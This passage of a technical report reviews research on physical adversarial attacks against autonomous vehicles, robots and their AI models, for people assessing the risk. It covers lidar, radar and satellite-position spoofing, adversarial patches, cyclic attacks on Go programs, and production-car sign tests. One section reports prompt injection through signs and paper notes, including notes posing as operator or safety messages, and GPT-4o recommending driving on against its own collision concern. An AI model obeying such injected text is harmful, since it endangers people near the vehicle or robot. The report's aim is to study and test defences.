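This is strong evidence for lidar A. The detector nearly always found the pedestrian without the attack and nearly always missed them with it, right up to the braking distance. The evidence for lidar B is much less clear. If a success means any scan in which the detector missed the pedestrian, then at 20 to 30 metres it missed them 50% of the time under attack and 51% of the time without one, so the attack made no measurable difference at the distance where it would have mattered most. A headline success rate should always be accompanied by the miss rate without the attack.

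Sato and colleagues also attacked a vehicle running Autoware, an open-source self-driving system. At 5 km/h, it drove into an inflatable mock car that it had stopped for without the attack. At 15 km/h, it stopped in front of a wall that did not exist and stayed there until the attack ended. The test site limited both speeds. The vehicle's object detector grouped nearby points by a fixed rule and contained no trained model, so the test is a borderline case of an adversarial input. It is still relevant to joint failure because false lidar data can mislead a rule as well as a model, so two firms with different software and the same lidar may share the weakness.

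However, a single device can follow only one lidar at a time, so to stop 50 cars at once an attacker would need about 50 devices with a clear line of sight.

Attackers are also limited in where they can make a false object appear. In *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and concluded that creating a false object within five metres is still difficult against modern lidars and robust detectors. They think a moving false object at medium range is more practical. The car's software tracks the object over several scans and predicts that it will cross the car's path, so the planner brakes. A tester who only places stationary false objects close to the car would miss this attack.

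Some attacks on lidar need no transmitter. An angled mirror deflects the lidar's pulse to the side, where it hits another object and returns by the same path. The lidar calculates the object's position as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line. If the mirror is 10 metres ahead and the pulse then travels 6 metres to a parked van, the lidar reports a surface 16 metres straight ahead and misses whatever is behind the mirror. *Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this effect in controlled real-world experiments and used it to disrupt object detection in Autoware. Mirrors are cheap, need no tracking and affect every lidar that passes at the right angle, so they belong in a test plan alongside the more elaborate laser attacks. The false returns are not necessarily hard to filter out. *MirrorGuard* (2026) reports software that removed 96% of them in nine real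 recordings.

Attackers may also be able to use electromagnetic interference. The abstract in Security Boulevard's *NDSS 2025* (2025) describes work at Zhejiang University on using it, instead of laser light, to manipulate a lidar's output.

Many automated vehicles also use lidar to locate themselves by matching each scan to a stored map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) injected false points at places where the match was fragile. This shifted the estimated position by more than 4.2 metres, which is more than the width of a typical lane, with all three matching methods tested on real ground vehicles. Such attacks often failed in city streets and indoors, where the scan has many distinctive shapes. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) raised the success rate there by changing the false points over time. A fair test should therefore include both an open road and a dense street, and report the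 position error in metres.

### False radar echoes and false positions

Automotive radar sends out a radio signal whose frequency rises and falls in a known pattern. The delay of the echo gives the distance to an object, and a shift in the echo's frequency gives the object's speed. An attacker can jam the radar by covering the echo with noise, or spoof it by imitating the echo. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) surveys both kinds of attack, including tests on a production car. False signals in those tests made the radar report obstacles that did not exist or miss real ones. Other researchers have used inexpensive hardware to make radar report false distances.

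A radio beam is wider than a laser beam, so aiming is generally easier, but the timing is just as demanding. The false echo's distance and speed should also agree. If an object's reported distance falls by 10 metres every second while its frequency shift is that of a stationary object, a simple check can reject it. The survey describes an attack that fakes distance and speed together, and a test that fakes only one of them is too easy for the radar to pass.

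Satellite positioning is even more vulnerable at the signal level, because the true signals come from about 20,000 kilometres away and are very faint when they arrive. In a gradual takeover, the attacker transmits copies aligned with the true signals, then slowly raises the power until the receiver follows the copies. *GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications* (2026) sets up a test bench for this attack with a vehicle's communications unit. It also cites a standard catalogue of attacks that rates the method as potentially severe but highly unlikely, because of the knowledge and equipment required.

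*Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) considers false positions that stay frozen while the car drives, false positions that move while the car stands still, and false turns. The researchers created their test data by editing the coordinates in recorded drives, which is a reasonable way to test an alarm but assumes that the attacker has already captured the receiver. A complete test feeds false satellite signals to the receiver and measures how long the capture takes, using a cable or a shielded room because the signals can disturb other users.

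The slow attack is the hardest to notice. If the false position moves sideways by 0.1 metres each second, no single step looks odd, but after 30 seconds the error is 3 metres, most of a lane. Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026), in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving*, compare the car's movement according to satellite signals with its movement according to its own sensors, and track how the mismatch grows. On one of three real driving datasets, their method detected both changes from normal signals to an attack within four measurements.

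False positioning signals can capture many receivers at once, but reaching more vehicles also makes the attack easier to detect, and an exposure estimate should include this trade-off. Receivers that lock onto the same false signals compute much the same position, wherever they are. A gradual takeover starts from one car's true position, so a car 300 metres away would see its position jump by about 300 metres. A vehicle that checks its position against its wheel measurements and map should reject that jump. An area-wide signal is therefore most dangerous for vehicles without such a check and for fleets that stop when they reject a position. In the scope statement for the hypothetical operator, the figure of 120 affected cars would hold only if every car either lacked the check or stopped after rejecting the position.

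### When sensors can check each other

Developers often respond to these results by noting that their vehicles combine several sensors. How much this helps depends first on the rule for settling disagreements between sensors. Suppose an attacker can fool the camera half the time and the lidar a tenth of the time, using separate attacks that succeed independently, and that these rates are the same for creating a false object and hiding a real one.

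| Rule | False object accepted | Real object missed |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensors must report the object | 5% | 55% |
| One sensor's report is enough | 55% | 5% |

If a vehicle stops only when both sensors detect an object, an attacker must fool both to stop it with a false object, but only one to hide a real object. If it stops when either sensor detects an object, the reverse is true. Real systems usually weigh the sensors' data instead of applying a fixed rule, but the trade-off remains. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat a false reading as carrying through to the rest of the system only if it dominates the combined result. A test report that states only that the vehicle "uses sensor fusion" leaves out which sensor dominates, and in which situations.

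Cross-checks help most when the attacker can't reach the second sensor from the roadside. Wheel and inertial sensors are the clearest examples. Nagata and colleagues used inertial data to detect their own lidar attack and reduce the resulting position error, and Sabir and colleagues' comparison works on the same principle. These sensors measure only the vehicle's own movement, so they can't help determine whether a pedestrian is ahead. Their errors also build up over time, which limits how long a vehicle can rely on them alone.

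A physical object can be designed to deceive more than one type of sensor, because cameras, lidar and radar all sense the same scene. The object's shape affects both its shading in the camera image and where lidar pulses return from. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes a 2021 study that used a 3D-printed object to deceive camera and lidar together and evaded every fusion detector the researchers tested. In 2024 another group designed one object against camera, lidar and radar. With such an object, the chance of deceiving all the sensors is no longer the product of the chances for each. If the sensors in the example always failed together, the 5% would become 10%, the rate for the sensor that is harder to deceive, and designing the object for both would probably raise that rate as well.

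An attacker can sometimes defeat the cross-check by fooling only the lidar. A camera measures direction well but distance poorly, so false lidar points placed along the line of sight to a real car still match the camera image. The system may then put the car at the wrong distance. The survey reports that a 2022 attack of this type compromised all eight perception methods tested, including some that combined camera and lidar.

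In the latest test of two coordinated attacks, Khan and Hasan (2026, *Cross-Modal Phantom*) inserted matching false cars and pedestrians into the camera pictures and lidar data of 400 recorded scenes, at 20 to 40 metres. The perception model reported the false object in 85.5% of the scenes. But they copied the objects from real scenes and edited them directly into the data, so the model was largely doing what it should do with good data. The figure also doesn't separate the effect of the camera picture from that of the lidar points. A real attacker would need two devices that hit the same spot in space within tens of milliseconds while the car moves, which Khan and Hasan leave to future work.

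Sato and colleagues consider fusion far from sufficient as a defence, and note that an attacker could aim several devices at several lidars. Their crash test can't settle this because they attacked a lidar-based detector, and the result doesn't show how an independent camera or radar check would have performed. The 3D-printed object is probably the greater concern for joint failure, because it needs no power, aiming or timing, and strangers can copy it as they would a printed sign. A tester should present such an object to each sensor alone and then to all of them together, with a plain object of the same size beside it. Each test should cover the full approach, from first possible detection to the braking distance.

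## Testing learned controllers and vision-language-action models

When a model chooses actions, testers have to record both whether the system finished its task and whether it moved unsafely on the way, because an attack can worsen one without worsening the other. A camera test, by contrast, can end once the system misses a pedestrian. Researchers have attacked models that choose actions mostly in simulation, on recorded images or on laboratory robots. The closest they have come to attacking a deployed product is attacking programs that play the board game Go.

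### Altered observations

A policy is the learned rule that turns what a system observes into its next action. In reinforcement learning, the developer trains the policy by trial and error, rewarding good outcomes. The simplest attack alters the observation. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) tested this attack, with white-box access, on policies trained with three algorithms to play four Atari games. All were vulnerable, though those from two of the algorithms seemed more resistant. Images altered to attack one policy also interfered with other policies trained on the same game.

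Unlike a wrong label, a wrong action changes what the system observes next. If false observations push a drone 2 centimetres sideways at each of ten steps a second, it will be a metre off course after five seconds. The attacker may not need to interfere at every step. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) describes attacks that made driving policies leave their lane or hit obstacles. One needed only a few well-timed disturbances to do about as much harm as continuous interference. But many of these methods assume that the attacker can alter the data from every sensor, as *STA* (2026) points out. Few outsiders could do that to a vehicle with cameras and lidar.

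An operator who watches only a controller's task score can miss the harm an attack does to its safety. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) tested attacks on controllers for simulated cars and drones that had learned to keep their safety cost (the sum of penalties for breaking safety limits) low. On one drone task, the average safety cost per run was zero without an attack, 8.68 with the smallest alteration to the controller's observations and 256.14 with the largest. The task score rose from 829 with the smallest alteration to 964 with the largest.

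Total cost can also be misleading. When the researchers allowed still larger alterations, the cost per step kept rising, but 94% of runs ended early and the shorter runs had lower totals. A test report should therefore include violations per minute and how the runs ended. It should also include results for random alterations of the same size, because in 3 of the study's 15 settings at least one kind of random alteration did as much harm as the attack.

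In other cases, random tests find no failures. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024) ran four standard tests on the controller of a simulated four-legged robot. None caused a failure in 1,000 trials, but a second policy, trained to choose when and how to push the robot, made it fail every time. A thousand trials without a failure suggest a failure rate below about 0.3%, but only for pushes of the kind tested. The trained attacker received the same observations as the robot's controller, which a person in the street would not have.

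### Opponents whose legal moves cause the error

An outsider can rarely edit a machine's sensor data but can often share a road or a room with it. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied attacks that rely only on the outsider's behaviour. In contests between two simulated humanoid robots, they trained one to exploit the other's fixed policy. The attacking robot won reliably with movements that looked random and uncoordinated. Further training protected the victim against that opponent, but repeating the attack produced a new opponent that won.

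The humanoids were not very skilled, so stronger systems might not share their weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* by attacking KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which plays far better than any human. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that looks ahead. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move.

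The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its parameters. They trained an adversary program by playing it against a frozen copy of KataGo. The first adversary caused KataGo to end games too early. A hand-written rule stopped this, and that adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. The attackers repeated the training against the protected version and found a deeper problem, now known as the cyclic weakness.

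The second adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture. Human players can easily avoid the trap, and the adversary loses to amateurs.

The adversary won every game when KataGo played without search. With search, KataGo still lost 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits per move, 82% at a million and 72% at ten million, though the last two figures come from only 50 games each. At ten million visits, each move takes more than an hour on high-end home hardware. More computation helps, but a vehicle that must decide in a fraction of a second can't use much of it.

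The adversary had trained only against KataGo, and it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, then studied the adversary's games and learned to set the trap by hand. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that strangers ran on a public server, and he also beat Leela Zero. Wang and colleagues report that other people have since used the same method to beat ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt, a closed program from Tencent. Many systems can therefore share a weakness even when one fixed attack rarely transfers between them, because a person can adapt the idea to each system. An insurer who looked only at the transfer rates might wrongly conclude that the programs' weaknesses were nearly independent.

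KataGo's developer began adding cyclic positions to its training in December 2022. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but it won again after further training against the repaired network. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this repair and two other defences. For one, they alternated between training an attacker and training the defender for nine rounds. For the other, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of network. The table shows how often newly trained cyclic attacks beat each version. The second figure for December 2023 comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

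| Repair | Attacker's win rate | Defender's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions in training, network of May 2023 | 47% | 4,096 |
| More of the same, network of December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| Same network, more search | 27% | 65,536 |
| Newly found attacks added to training, network of May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

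The repairs reliably stopped the attacks used in training and increased the computation needed for new ones, but none withstood every new attack. One new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender, beat the nine-round version in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits. If a firm says it has retrained its model against a known attack, an assessor should therefore ask how the retrained model performed against a new one. These networks date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

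The vision transformer result matters most for correlated failure across firms. Tseng and colleagues think the type of network is a less likely cause of the weakness than self-play, which means training a program mainly against itself. If they are right, switching to another type of network might not remove the weakness, and two firms with different networks could share it because they used the same training method.

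Go is also an unusually convenient target because the attackers could play as many games as they liked against an exact copy of the program. Attackers would need a good simulator and something close to the firm's own planner to practice this way against a robotaxi.

### How a VLA turns pictures and words into movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. It typically works like this:

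1. A vision encoder divides each picture into small squares and converts each square into a list of numbers, its features.
2. The model converts the instruction, such as "put the bottle in the bin", into similar lists. It also takes in the robot's joint angles and the position of its grippers.
3. Attention layers weigh the parts of the picture against the words, so that the squares showing the bottle affect the movement more than those showing the wall.
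4. An action generator produces a short sequence of movements. In a common format, each movement is seven numbers: three for the change in position, three for rotation, and one that opens or closes the gripper.
5. A conventional controller turns these numbers into motor commands. The robot moves, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats.

An adversarial patch enters at the first step, but attackers can design it to do its damage at any of several later points.

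An adversarial patch can corrupt a vision-language-action model's visual features. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) examined a patch designed only to make the predicted movement as wrong as possible. The patch produced features resembling those of a robot at the patch's location, which suggests that the model lost track of where its arm was. The researchers then extended the attack to also suppress the features at the arm's true position. Joint sensors still measure that position correctly, so a separate check could in principle detect the mismatch between their readings and the visual features.

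An adversarial patch can stop a vision-language-action model from linking an instruction to the object it refers to. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, used the model's attention maps to find which parts of the image mattered for the instruction, and placed the patch there. They optimised the patch to make the model lose the target object and to make the arm's path more curved. Their attacker saw only the start of the task and could not change the patch afterwards, which is more realistic than assuming knowledge of the whole movement. The attack reduced task success in simulation and on a real robot.

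An attack can also target the robot's movement. The natural-looking patch in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) steers the robot towards an action the attacker has chosen, and the attacker can design the patch using only the model's outputs. *ExecGap* (2026) instead pushes the model towards commands that the arm cannot carry out well. This attack requires white-box access to the model and detailed knowledge of the robot's mechanics, so it is mainly relevant to insiders and to robots built from public designs.

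The consequences of an attack depend on the robot's task. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026) tested three learned policies on suturing and on removing damaged tissue. Altered camera images lowered their success rates by 63% to 67% on average, and suturing errors could snap the needle. Some of the attacks change individual pixels in the video feed. An attacker would need access to that feed, so these attacks are closer to a software intrusion than to an object left in the room.

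### A patterned ball tested on two VLAs

In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) described a single object that can disrupt many tasks and that anyone could leave in a room. It is a ball with a radius of 3 centimetres and a computed surface pattern. They designed it for two VLAs, Pi0 and RDT, and tested it on 13 tasks for a two-armed robot, such as opening a laptop, shaking a bottle and pressing a stapler.

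The attack uses only the models' outputs. At each step, it picks a small random change for every pixel of the pattern, runs the robot in simulation with the change added and again with it subtracted, and compares the attacker's loss in the two runs. If the loss is 0.48 with the change added and 0.52 with it subtracted, the attack moves the pattern slightly in the direction of the change. The loss gives most weight to failed tasks, then to deviation from the normal path and to jerky changes of direction. With 500 steps for each pair of model and task, the search needs at least 26,000 simulated runs. An attacker could not do this unnoticed on a working robot, and so must be able to run the model, or a good surrogate, in a simulator.

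The table gives average task success, calculated from the results for each task. The study's own averages for the simulations differ from these by up to 2.4 percentage points.

| Model and setting | Without the ball | With the ball |
|---|---|---|
| RDT, simulation, clean table | 60% | 27% |
| RDT, simulation, clutter and varied lighting | 33% | 2% |
| Pi0, simulation, clean table | 77% | 37% |
| Pi0, simulation, clutter and varied lighting | 36% | 2% |
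| RDT, laboratory robot, five tasks | 43% | 18% |
| Pi0, laboratory robot, five tasks | 60% | 28% |

On the laboratory robot, Pi0's failure rate rose from 40% to 72%, and RDT's rose from 57% to 82%. The study also reports a "transfer rate" of about 81% to 82%, which is the share of the simulated drop in success that remained on the real robot, not a failure rate.

The effect is large, but Yang and colleagues report no result for a plain ball of the same size. Clutter and varied lighting alone cut RDT's success from 60% to 33%, so an ordinary unfamiliar object might explain part of the drop. They optimised one pattern on both models and report no test on a third, so "universal" here means across the tasks and the two models used in the design. Each simulated rate is an average over 10 runs with different random seeds, but they don't say how many attempts each run contained or how many trials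 they made on the real robot. They measured failed tasks and deviations from the normal path, but not collisions or contact forces, so the results don't distinguish failures that may be harmless, such as not picking up a bottle, from dangerous ones, such as swinging an arm at a colleague.

Success in simulation fell by 31 to 40 points when all three cameras could see the ball, and by 14 to 19 points when only one could. The robot's wrist cameras mattered more than the overhead one. A test should therefore vary the ball's position and repeat every position with a plain ball.

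### Commands written on signs and objects

Some robots and vehicles use a vision-language model to plan and a separate controller to carry out the plan. Because the model can read text in images, an attacker can give it instructions by placing text in the camera's view. This is a form of prompt injection, in which a model follows text that it should treat as data.

*CHAI* (command hijacking against embodied AI; Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) searches for signs that work from many viewpoints. A language model generates short commands, tests them on the target model and uses the failures to improve later attempts. A second search combines the best wordings with different colours. The attacker sees only the target's answers, but the paper assumes the attacker knows the developer's written instructions to the target.

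The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model InternVL. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted, without and with the sign. The first three rows show results for pictures that were not used to design the signs.

| Platform | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone choosing a roof to land on (simulated pictures) | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
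| Drone looking for a police car (simulated pictures) | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| DriveLM, a research driving agent (recorded street pictures) | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Small laboratory vehicle, printed sign on the vehicle ahead | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Small laboratory vehicle, printed sign beside the path | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

For GPT-4o, nearly all of the effect comes from the sign. InternVL already gave the unsafe driving answer in a third of cases, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points. In the laboratory, Burbano and colleagues scored the model's answers to photographs from the vehicle's camera, so the 88% figure measures wrong commands, not crashes. In one case, GPT-4o's written reasoning mentioned the risk of a collision but still recommended driving on because the sign suggested it was safe.

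In one test, the wrong answer did lead to a movement. A simulated drone always chose the safer of two roofs until the hazardous one had a sign reading "Safe to land". It then went to the hazardous roof in 92% of runs.

Unoptimised signs work less often. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) tested 20 plainly worded notes, placed on a table where a robot arm was supposed to sort fruit and vegetables into baskets. They gave three models overhead photographs of the scene and asked for a plan, but the arm never moved. GPT-4o followed the notes in 27.0% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 29.4% and Qwen3-VL-32B in 5.0%. The 5,670 trials provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials would, because each combination of note, command and layout appears ten times with the same picture.

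More detailed commands didn't protect the models. When the operator spelled out the full sorting rule, Gemini followed the notes in 41.2% of trials, compared with 21.3% when the command named only the destination. Notes disguised as messages from an operator or safety system, and notes that forbade the correct basket, worked on all three models. These notes pose the most worrying risk of correlated failure, because the same note could affect robots from firms that buy their models from different suppliers.

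Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, argue that earlier work, including CHAI, makes the attack too easy. If the model has only been asked which action a vehicle should take, a sign saying "turn left" may be the best information it has. They gave seven models an explicit task that the sign contradicted. Several models could read the signs well but often acted on them in fewer than 10% of cases. Models with better spatial perception tended to follow harmful signs more readily than helpful ones. The lower rates in the sorting study fit this criticism, although that study also differed in its notes and in two of its models.

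A robot that ignored all text would be safe from these attacks but might drive past a sign about a closed road. Chang and colleagues therefore tested signs with false commands and signs with genuine warnings. An assessor should do the same, pairing each false command with a genuine warning of similar wording and size, in a scene where obeying the warning is correct, and reporting separately how often the robot obeys each.

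## Checking whether a fooled model changes what the vehicle does

Many of the success rates reported for altered signs, patches and written commands are model-level, meaning they count wrong outputs from one model. An assessor needs system-level rates, which count how often the vehicle moves differently or shows its driver something false. The two rates can differ widely. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested published stop-sign hiding attacks on four object detectors. The highest-scoring attack hid the sign in 71.2% of pictures. In simulated driving, with ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph, none of the attacks made the car cross the stop line.

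The researchers printed the altered signs at full size, filmed them from the driving lane at distances from 45 down to 4 metres, and measured how often each detector found them in each distance range. In the simulator, they removed detections to match those rates and passed the rest to a tracker, which follows an object from picture to picture, and then to a planner and a controller. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to brake. One attack hid the sign from the detector YOLOv3 in 53.1% of pictures, but nearly all of those misses were at longer distances. Between 15 and 20 metres, YOLOv3 found the sign 90.4% of the time, so the tracker picked it up before the car had to brake.

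The 71.2% also includes many misses that the attack didn't cause. The detector in that test, YOLOv2, never found the clean sign beyond 20 metres either. Averaged over the same distance ranges, it missed the clean sign about 66% of the time, so the attack added only about 5 percentage points.

Hiding attacks can still work on a whole driving system. Wang and colleagues redesigned them to account for the braking distance and how large the sign appears at each distance, and the share of runs in which the car crossed the stop line rose by about 70 percentage points. An assessor who tests only with older patterns will probably underestimate what a determined attacker could do.

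### What can overrule a fooled model

Trackers typically keep an object for up to three seconds after the detector loses it. A map that records a stop sign can let the car stop even if the camera never detects the sign, though no map records pedestrians. Planning rules, limits on commands and emergency brakes act later, and each helps against only some errors.

Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested three open-source driving programs against patches placed in the CARLA driving simulator. They had white-box access to the camera models and made separate patches for each program. Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three. They report a control only for TCP, where a patch of random noise in the same place had no effect.

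Patches designed to steer the car into the oncoming lane or past a turn failed. They made the models in TCP and a second program, NEAT, predict the wrong direction, but the cars kept to their routes. TCP compares the model's planned path with the next point on its satellite-navigation route and steers towards that point if the two differ too much. When Wong and colleagues switched this rule off, the patch made the car leave its lane. The car running NEAT stayed on course even with NEAT's own rule switched off, probably because of its low-level controller.

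The rules that blocked false steering had no effect on false stopping, presumably because a stopped car has not left its route. If several firms also treat stopping as the safe choice, an input that stops cars is more likely to affect all those firms than one that steers cars. But Wong and colleagues tested only two places in one simulated town. A steering rule that relies on satellite positioning would also be weaker against an attacker who can falsify it.

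Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, studied the last safeguards before a crash. They simulated OpenPilot, a driver-assistance program that owners can add to many production cars, and imitated patches by writing errors into its model's output. They tested it with emergency braking turned off, relying on the same deceived model, or using an independent sensor. They concluded that the independent sensor was critical, and that attacks on steering were harder to counter than attacks on following distance. Some cars switch off emergency braking while driver assistance is active, so a car sold with the feature may not brake during an attack.

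One safeguard can also interfere with another. OpenPilot limits braking commands to 3.5 metres per second squared. This reduces the danger to the car behind if the system brakes for a false emergency, but a car at 50 mph then needs about 71 metres to stop, instead of about 25 metres at 9.8 metres per second squared. Chen and colleagues let emergency braking override the limit, and a tester should confirm that the real vehicle does the same. A human driver may also intervene too late. At 50 mph, a car covers 56 metres in 2.5 seconds, the average reaction time used in the study.

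### Three published attacks on four production cars

Ningfei Wang and several of the researchers from the 2023 study then tested four car models that anyone can buy, which they borrowed or rented from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They reported the results in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), which they presented at a security conference in 2025. Car 1 could read stop signs, cars 3 and 4 could read speed limit signs, and car 2 could read both, which gave five functions to attack.

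They chose three hiding attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, that earlier papers had shown to transfer between models in the physical world. None had public code, so they rebuilt all three after consulting the original researchers. In the original set-ups, the rebuilt attacks succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time, compared with published rates of 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8%. Faulty rebuilding is therefore unlikely to explain the later results.

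The researchers could not inspect the cars' models, so they designed each attack on two surrogates, the detectors YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. For each of the 30 combinations of three attacks, two surrogates and five functions, they drove the car past the printed sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or on passing a speed limit sign. The cars displayed the unaltered signs in every run.

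| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Functions fooled, YOLOv5 surrogate | Functions fooled, Faster R-CNN surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 (car 2, stop sign) |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 5 (car 2, stop sign) | 0 of 5 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Every combination gave the same result in all three runs. Two of the 30 combinations succeeded (6.67%), while the transfer rates in the original papers average 51.6%. The published rates also didn't predict which attack would work. RP2 had the lowest rate but fooled a car in all three runs. FTE had the highest rate, and its original paper reported success against a production car, but it fooled none of these four cars.

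The two percentages also measure different things. The published rates come from models' outputs on pictures, while the 6.67% is a share of combinations of attack, surrogate and function, not the probability that a car is vulnerable. For example, an attacker who put up all six stop-sign patterns would have fooled one of the two cars that recognize stop signs.

The risk of failure across firms depends partly on whether the same pattern can fool more than one car. The researchers printed six altered stop signs and six altered speed limit signs. They tried each stop sign on two cars and each speed limit sign on three, and none fooled more than one car. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because even if the 12 patterns were independent samples, the result would be compatible with up to about 22% of such patterns fooling more than one car.

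### When a car remembers one glimpse

Wang and colleagues found that how the cars handle signs after detecting them may explain the low success rate. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had been. Cars 2, 3 and 4 behaved as if the sign were still there in every run, and car 1 never did. The three cars apparently stored the sign's type and location until they had passed it, because a tracker that keeps objects for only a few seconds would have dropped the sign by then.

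With such a memory, the earlier calculation for single pictures applies to longer stretches of the approach. Divide the approach into m segments, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and let f₁ to fₘ be the attack's success rates in them. If the segments are independent,

hiding success = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

appearing success = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

If ten segments were independent, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time in each segment would succeed overall with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An appearing attack that works only 10% of the time in each segment would succeed with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Real segments, like single pictures, are not independent. If an attack always worked in all ten segments or in none, the overall rates would be 90% and 10%, and the rates for a real approach fall between these and the independent rates.

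The number of segments depends on speed:

m = d / (v × t)

Here d is the distance at which the car can first detect the sign, v is its speed, and t is the time it needs to memorise the sign, which was at most one second for the cars with memory. If d is 30 metres and t is half a second, there are about 4.5 segments at 30 mph, and a hiding attack with 90% success in each segment succeeds overall 62% of the time. At 5 mph there are about 27 segments, and the same attack succeeds 6% of the time. By this formula, the slow drive on the parking roof was a much harder test for hiding attacks than a street would be, so 6.67% may be too low for normal driving.

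Wang and colleagues also filmed printed stop signs outdoors and applied the formulas to the detection rates, averaging over speeds from 25 to 35 mph and memory times of up to one second.

| Hiding attack | Average success over all distances | Success allowing for memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2, white-box | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB, white-box | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE, white-box | 47.5% | 5.2% |
| All three, transferred to six other models | 39.1% | 12.6% |

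RP2's rate falls so far because it hid the sign in only 10% of pictures at 5 to 10 metres. Appearing attacks show the reverse. SIB's appearing attack, when transferred to the six other models, succeeded 64.2% of the time after allowing for memory, compared with 12.4% for its hiding attack.

But memory doesn't explain the differences between the cars. Car 1 had no memory and resisted all six stop-sign patterns, while car 2, the only car that an attack fooled, remembered both types of sign. The scoring may partly explain this, since an attack could have counted as a failure if car 1 displayed the stop sign even briefly before passing it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the makers may have tuned the vulnerable function to avoid false alarms, or may not yet have adopted newer models, but the researchers could not inspect the software to check.

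A later test supports the prediction that false signs are the easier attack. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Ma, Wang and colleagues printed posters that looked like logos or street art and drove two production cars past them, ten times in each scenario. After each run they moved the car away to clear its sign memory. The cars displayed a false 5 km/h limit or a false "children crossing" sign in 97% of runs. Ma and colleagues don't say whether any single poster fooled both cars, and they recorded only what the cars displayed.

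A single detection may change what the car displays but come too late to change its speed. In Ma and colleagues' driving simulations, their false stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs, while three older designs never did. The car detected the older signs only at short range, too late to affect its decision. To predict braking, an assessor should therefore count only the segments in which the car still has time to react.

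### Limits of the four-car test, and the missing suppliers

The researchers tested on sunny afternoons, so the results are little evidence of what would happen in rain or at night. They also made few runs, and an attack that fails three times out of three could still have a true success rate of up to 63%, although Wang and colleagues note that each approach gives the attack many chances to fail. Thirty runs for each sign would have taken at least ten hours per car, and the light would have changed. The researchers measured what the driver saw, not whether the car braked. The makers may also have changed the software since.

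Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This figure includes every car sold by five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four brands. The estimate holds only if each brand uses much the same system in all its models, and they offer no evidence of this.

The paper's largest gap for assessing joint failure is that it doesn't identify which cars shared a supplier. The four cars are among five models it lists (the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson), but under an agreement with the manufacturers, it doesn't match results to models. It also doesn't name any supplier of cameras, chips or recognition software.

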